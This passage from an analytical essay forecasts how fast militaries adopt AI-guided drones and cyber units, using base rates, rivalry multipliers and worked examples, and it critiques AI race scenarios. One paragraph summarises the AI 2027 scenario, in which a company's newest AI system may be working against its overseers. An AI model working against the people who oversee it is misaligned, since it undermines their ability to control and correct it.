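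*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) illustrates the problem with a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and one battle isn't enough to tell which. The remedy is to look at all the battles in which generals gave themselves a 70% chance and check how often they won. For cyber units, researchers could take every state that had none in 2017, group the states by their predicted probability of having one by a fixed date, and count how many in each group did. They could then repeat this without the variables for rivals and see whether the forecasts got worse.

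### A forecast step by step

Suppose someone asks whether a middle power with a decent drone industry and one hostile neighbour will field an AI-guided drone unit within five years. Every number below is illustrative.

1. **Define the event and the stage.** Here it is a named unit that has received attack drones able to finish their approach without a radio link, and has trained with them. An announcement doesn't count. This takes more care than it seems to need. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, list ambiguous start and completion dates among the serious problems of nuclear research, and drone programmes are no clearer.
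2. **Take a base rate from comparable technologies.** States have recently acquired armed MALE drones at about 3% a year and first cyber forces at about 2%. Small guided drones are cheaper, so let the chance that an average state starts a serious programme be 4% a year.
3. **Adjust for capacity and access.** The drone industry doubles the rate, and a willing foreign supplier of the guidance modules raises it by half. This gives 4% × 2 × 1.5 = 12% a year.
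4. **Adjust for rivalry.** Multiply by 1 if the neighbour's lead makes no difference, and by 1.5 or 2 if it does.
5. **Allow for delivery.** If two years pass between a firm decision and a trained unit, only decisions in the first three years count.
6. **Add the chance of a war or a striking demonstration.**

Leaving out the last step, the probability of a working unit within five years is

1 − (1 − h)^(5 − d)

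where h is the yearly chance of starting and d is the delivery time in years.

| Effect of rivalry | Yearly chance of starting | Programme started within five years | Working unit, two-year delivery | Working unit, one-year delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 12% | 47% | 32% | 40% |
| × 1.5 | 18% | 63% | 45% | 55% |
| × 2 | 24% | 75% | 56% | 67% |

In this example, if rivalry doubles the yearly chance of starting a programme, the probability of a working unit rises from 32% to 56%. A forecaster who mistook a started programme for a working unit would make an error of roughly the same size, 19 points in the bottom row.

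Supply can matter more than fear. If no foreign company will sell the guidance modules and the access factor falls from 1.5 to 0.3, the yearly chance of starting drops to 2.4%. Even if fear then doubles that chance, the state has a 14% chance of a working unit in five years, compared with 32% for the calm state with a supplier. If full use takes another four years of training and reorganisation after the first unit, the chance of reaching it within the same five years is close to zero in every row.

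War could also affect the forecast. Suppose there were a 10% chance that, early in the period, the state goes to war or sees a neighbour win one with such drones, and that either event would raise the probability of a working unit to 80%. Under these assumptions, and with two-year delivery, the three estimates become 37%, 48% and 58%. Weighting the three rivalry multipliers at 40%, 40% and 20% gives a combined estimate of about 46%.

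This method can easily count the same thing twice. A base rate taken from all states already includes some with frightened leaders and some that were at war, so the multipliers should compare this state with the average one, not with one that is at peace and unafraid. Rivalry may also be why the state has a drone industry or an ally willing to supply it, in which case step 3 already includes some of rivalry's effect.

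A rivalry multiplier of 1 to 2 seems reasonable for starting a programme, although findings on cyber forces are mixed about the effect of a rival having its own unit. For the time from a contract to a trained unit, past cases give little reason to assume that rivalry has any effect in peacetime, unless the equipment is nearly ready and is held up mainly by a lack of money or permission, as Polaris was.

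### The race in AI scenarios

Writers who imagine the next few years of AI often rely on race pressure. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In the story, an American company is a few months ahead of its Chinese competitor. In late 2027, a committee of executives and officials learns that the company's newest AI system may be working against them. In one of the two endings, the committee keeps using the system, largely because it fears China will catch up. A more advanced successor warns the armed forces about new Chinese weapons and promises better ones within months, and converted factories soon produce about a million robots a month.

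The record supports the committee's decision fairly well. Fear of a rival helps persuade officials to approve military programmes and discourages them from stopping. In the early 1960s the United States kept building missiles after its own satellites had shown that the Soviet Union was behind, and the Pentagon kept hurrying on AI even after a defence strategy played down the threat from China.

Frightened governments have sometimes fielded equipment they already had within months, but in none of the cases from the dreadnought to Replicator did fear produce a whole new class of weapon that quickly. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute the speed in their scenario to superintelligent AI that designs the weapons and manages the factories. Past delivery times may be a poor guide if such AI exists, but the race alone can't produce new weapons that fast, so a reader who doubts the superintelligence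 has reason to doubt the military dates as well.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that even a short lead in superintelligence could be decisive in war, and that the US government would take charge of a national AI project by 2027 or 2028. The Manhattan Project is an obvious model for such a project, but fear of a German bomb achieved little until better physics made a bomb look practical in time for the war. A laboratory lead also becomes a military lead only when troops receive the technology in quantity, which took the United States decades with guided bombs.

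Some forecasters instead underestimate how quickly AI will spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous, because organisations change slowly. This fits the US armed forces' slow adoption of autonomous drones quite well, but it fits less well with their use of Maven, which helped soldiers choose thousands of targets in Iran.

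### Why AI might be different

The evidence on older weapons would be a poor guide to how quickly militaries will adopt AI if AI removes the steps that used to take so long, and there are good reasons to think it might.

Companies pay for most AI development because they can sell it to civilians, as with the railways in Horowitz's example, so a defence ministry can start with a product that already works. AI is also easier to copy than a jet engine. Gilli and Gilli argued that a stolen blueprint for a jet engine leaves out most of what the engineers learned. But a trained AI model is a file of numbers that contains much of what its developers learned. A stolen copy works as well as the original if the thief has the right computers, and many developers publish their models for anyone to download.

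Software updates could shorten the last stage of adoption, which has usually been the longest. Equipping every squadron with a better aircraft takes decades, but better guidance software might reach every drone in a night if the drones have already been delivered and have suitable processors.

AI may also make up for some of the missing experts. Programming skill, measured by Olympiad medals, was the strongest significant predictor in Craig's model of cyber units. If AI systems can write and check the code, a state with few good programmers should be able to set up a useful unit much sooner. It is less clear how far this goes, because the medals could also reflect good universities or a competent civil service, which software doesn't directly provide.

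However, the parts of the job that happen outside the computer, such as testing, can slow adoption. If a developer releases a new version every four months and the armed forces need a year to test each one, troops must either use software that is three versions old or skip most of the tests. Rapid improvement is usually a reason to expect fast adoption, but in this case it causes delay. It can also tempt a buyer to wait for the next version.

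Suitable training data is also hard to get. Commercial image datasets may contain no thermal images of camouflaged missile launchers in snow, and the enemy will change the camouflage once it learns how the software identifies them. Ukraine collects this kind of data every day. A country at peace has to record it in staged scenes, buy it or get it from an ally.

Once a military has the software, it still has to fit it into its operations, and gaining users' trust may be the slowest part. One warship captain off Yemen had a software update but wouldn't install it. An army that depends on a company's software can also lose it quickly if the company or its government withdraws access, whereas rifles are harder to take back.

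These two sets of considerations don't simply cancel out, because AI is likely to shorten some stages and leave others alone. Take the invented drone programme from the discussion of Steckler's barriers, with three years for approval and contracts, three for engineering and tests, and four for training and reorganisation. Suppose AI cuts engineering and tests by 90%, and fear cuts approval to one year:

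| | First unit | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 years | 10 years |
| Fear only | 4 years | 8 years |
| AI only | 3.3 years | 7.3 years |
| Both | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |

In this example, fear shortens the wait for a first unit by a third without AI and by about 60% with it, because approval then makes up most of the remaining wait. AI could therefore make fear of falling behind a better predictor of first fielding than it was in the past, even if leaders are no more afraid. Full use in the example would still take more than five years.

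A 90% reduction is probably too high an estimate for any weapon that has to fly in bad weather and hit a moving target, because much of the testing takes place outdoors. It is more plausible for software that sorts images or drafts plans. The old pattern will therefore probably weaken first in headquarters and cyber units, and later in autonomous weapons.

Several things would show that it is breaking:

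- Armed forces in peacetime field a new kind of autonomous weapon within about two years of deciding to, and do so repeatedly. One success could be a product that was already on the shelf.
- The time from first unit to full use shrinks along with the time to the first unit. If the first falls to a few months and the second stays at a decade, only half the pattern has changed.
- Poor states with few programmers set up working cyber or drone units almost as soon as rich ones, without a large ally doing the work.
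- One operator routinely controls many drones in combat. The number of trained pilots would then no longer limit how fast a drone force can grow.
- States start programmes, and then receive equipment, soon after a rival does, while similar states with no such rival don't. This is the only item on the list that would directly support the claim about fear, and the others could all come true because the technology got easier.

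If the Autonomous Warfare Command has a headquarters, a commander and a budget by October 2027, that would be early evidence that the Pentagon can reorganise quickly, as Ukraine and Russia did while at war. Finding out whether the Pentagon had also fielded anything sooner would require counting the units that have autonomous drones, know how to use them and choose to take them on deployment.
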